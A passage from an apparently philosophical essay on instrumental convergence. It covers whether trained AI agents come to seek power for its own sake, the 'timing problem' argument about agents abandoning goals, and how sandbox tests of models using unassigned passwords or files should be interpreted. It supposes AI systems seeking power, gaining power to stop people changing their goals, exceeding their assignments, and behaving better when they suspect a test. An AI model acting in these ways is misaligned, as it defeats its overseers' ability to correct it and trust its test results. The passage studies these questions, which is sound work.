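The agent with the keys suggests a different route to power. Keys were useful only for opening chests, yet the agent kept collecting them when they no longer served that purpose. If a system often needed money or computing power to succeed in training, it might likewise come to want them for their own sake. It would then seek power without any reason passing from an end to a means, and it wouldn't stop when it had enough for its other goals. This would depend on how training shapes goals, and we couldn't derive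 it from instrumental rationality.

### Giving up the goal

So far we have assumed that the agent keeps its goal. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require it to. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends on the basis of reasons. Instrumental convergence is a thesis about means-rationality, since it is supposed to apply to agents whatever their ends. An agent is means-irrational if it fails to take a required means to a goal it has. The question is when an agent that gives up its goal would be means-irrational.

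Suppose Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she decides to abandon this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. Nobody offers her cake on Monday while she still has the goal, and she no longer has it when she turns down the slice. According to the paper, she therefore never fails to take a required means to a goal she has at the time.

A natural objection is that Ronya went wrong on Monday, when she still had the goal and could foresee that, without it, she would turn down the cake. If she had instead arranged to have her jaw wired shut on Tuesday, we would say that she had sabotaged her own goal. Southan, Ward and Semler agree that agents usually shouldn't deprive themselves of the means they will need. But they make an exception when the means is having the goal, because by the time the agent fails to achieve the goal, she no longer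 has it.

Critics reply that means-irrationality consists in not taking the necessary means, so an agent can be irrational in this way long before the end fails to come about. Suppose a student intends to graduate and knows that she won't unless she renews her enrolment by Monday. If she doesn't intend to renew it, she is incoherent on Monday, whatever happens in the exams. And if she knows that she won't graduate unless she keeps her ambition, she should also be incoherent if she doesn't intend to keep it.

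The critics seem right that it is incoherent to keep a goal while arranging to lose it. Suppose that on Monday Ronya intends to eat cake on Tuesday, but also books a hypnotist to remove that goal overnight. Her intentions conflict, but they wouldn't if she simply dropped the goal on Monday. On the wide-scope view of coherence, giving up an end is a permissible way to avoid incoherence. So it is plausible that an agent can abandon a goal without incoherence, though the argument from timing may not be the best way to show it.

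A separate reply concerns what agents would choose. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* sets out the standard argument that an agent fixated on maximising a utility function will never choose an action if it is intelligent enough to see that the action would alter that function, because it would then stop maximising the original one.

Whether this is right depends on what the agent is maximising. Suppose a system binds ten books a day and has 100 days left. Someone offers to bind 20 extra books today if the system will accept a change that, from tomorrow, makes it want only to bake cakes. If it cares about the total number of books, it compares 1,000 books with 30 and refuses. If it cares only about the books bound today, it compares 10 with 30 and accepts. If it cares about satisfying whatever goals it will have, without caring which ones, it should accept any change that gives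 it goals that are easier to satisfy.

Sometimes the best way to achieve a goal is to change it. Gallow imagines that his superintelligent agent, Sia, wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing the left button gives her the goal of pressing the right one, and pressing the right one restores her original goal. She could keep her original goal only by never pressing the left button, and then she would fail to achieve it.

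So the timing problem doesn't predict that agents will abandon their goals. For an agent like the bookbinder that counts all its books, keeping the goal is plainly the better option, even if coherence permits abandoning it. But if the argument works, we can't conclude that a system will protect its goals just because it is instrumentally rational. We also have to know whether its present preferences extend to the future.

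Rational agents may still seek power, since resources are just as useful to an agent that keeps its goal whether or not coherence requires it to do so. But the chance that its goal will change can affect its reasons for power. Suppose the agent with the demanding goal needs ten years to gather extreme resources, and has only a 0.5 chance of still having the goal by then. If the resources would do nothing for the goal once the agent had changed its mind, seeking them gives the goal a 0.30 chance of success instead of 0.60. Moderate resources, if the agent could use them straight away, would still give the goal a 0.20 chance, so the advantage of extreme resources falls from 0.40 to 0.10. An agent that expected its goal to drift would therefore have less reason to spend time gaining power. But if it expected other people to change its goal, and it cared about the distant future, it might have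 a reason to get enough power to prevent them.

### What tests of models could show

Researchers could test whether AI systems take helpful means that nobody assigned to them, but the results would need careful interpretation. Suppose they put a model in a sandbox, an environment meant to be sealed off from everything outside it, and deliberately leave some gaps. Suppose the model then uses passwords or files from outside in 40 per cent of scenarios, and a later model does so in 5 per cent.

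If the earlier model could also explain why such a shortcut is wrong, its result would count against the idea that a model that understands this won't take the shortcut. It wouldn't show that the model would take such means whatever its goal, because the percentages are shares of scenarios, not of possible goals, and people chose the tasks in the test. A model that takes a password to finish a difficult task may not need it for an easy one.

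The difference between the models would also be hard to explain by usefulness alone. Outside files would presumably help both models about equally, unless the later one was so capable that it seldom needed them, so the rates should be similar if only usefulness mattered. More likely, the models differed in how strongly something opposed the shortcut, or in the habits they had picked up in training. The low figure also calls for some caution, because a model that treats a situation as a possible test might behave better there than elsewhere.

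Borrowing a password also falls far short of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. It would show that a system sometimes goes beyond its assignment for a small gain, but not how far it would go or what risks it would take for a larger one.

A test of instrumental convergence would have to vary the goal and keep everything else the same. Researchers could give one model a demanding goal, an easy goal and a humble one, each time with access to the same credentials it hadn't been assigned, and see how often it took them. If it took them mainly for the demanding goal, that would suggest it was reasoning from ends to means and that its goals mattered a great deal. If it took them just as often when they were of no use, a habit from training would be the better explanation, and no transmission principle would account for the behavior.
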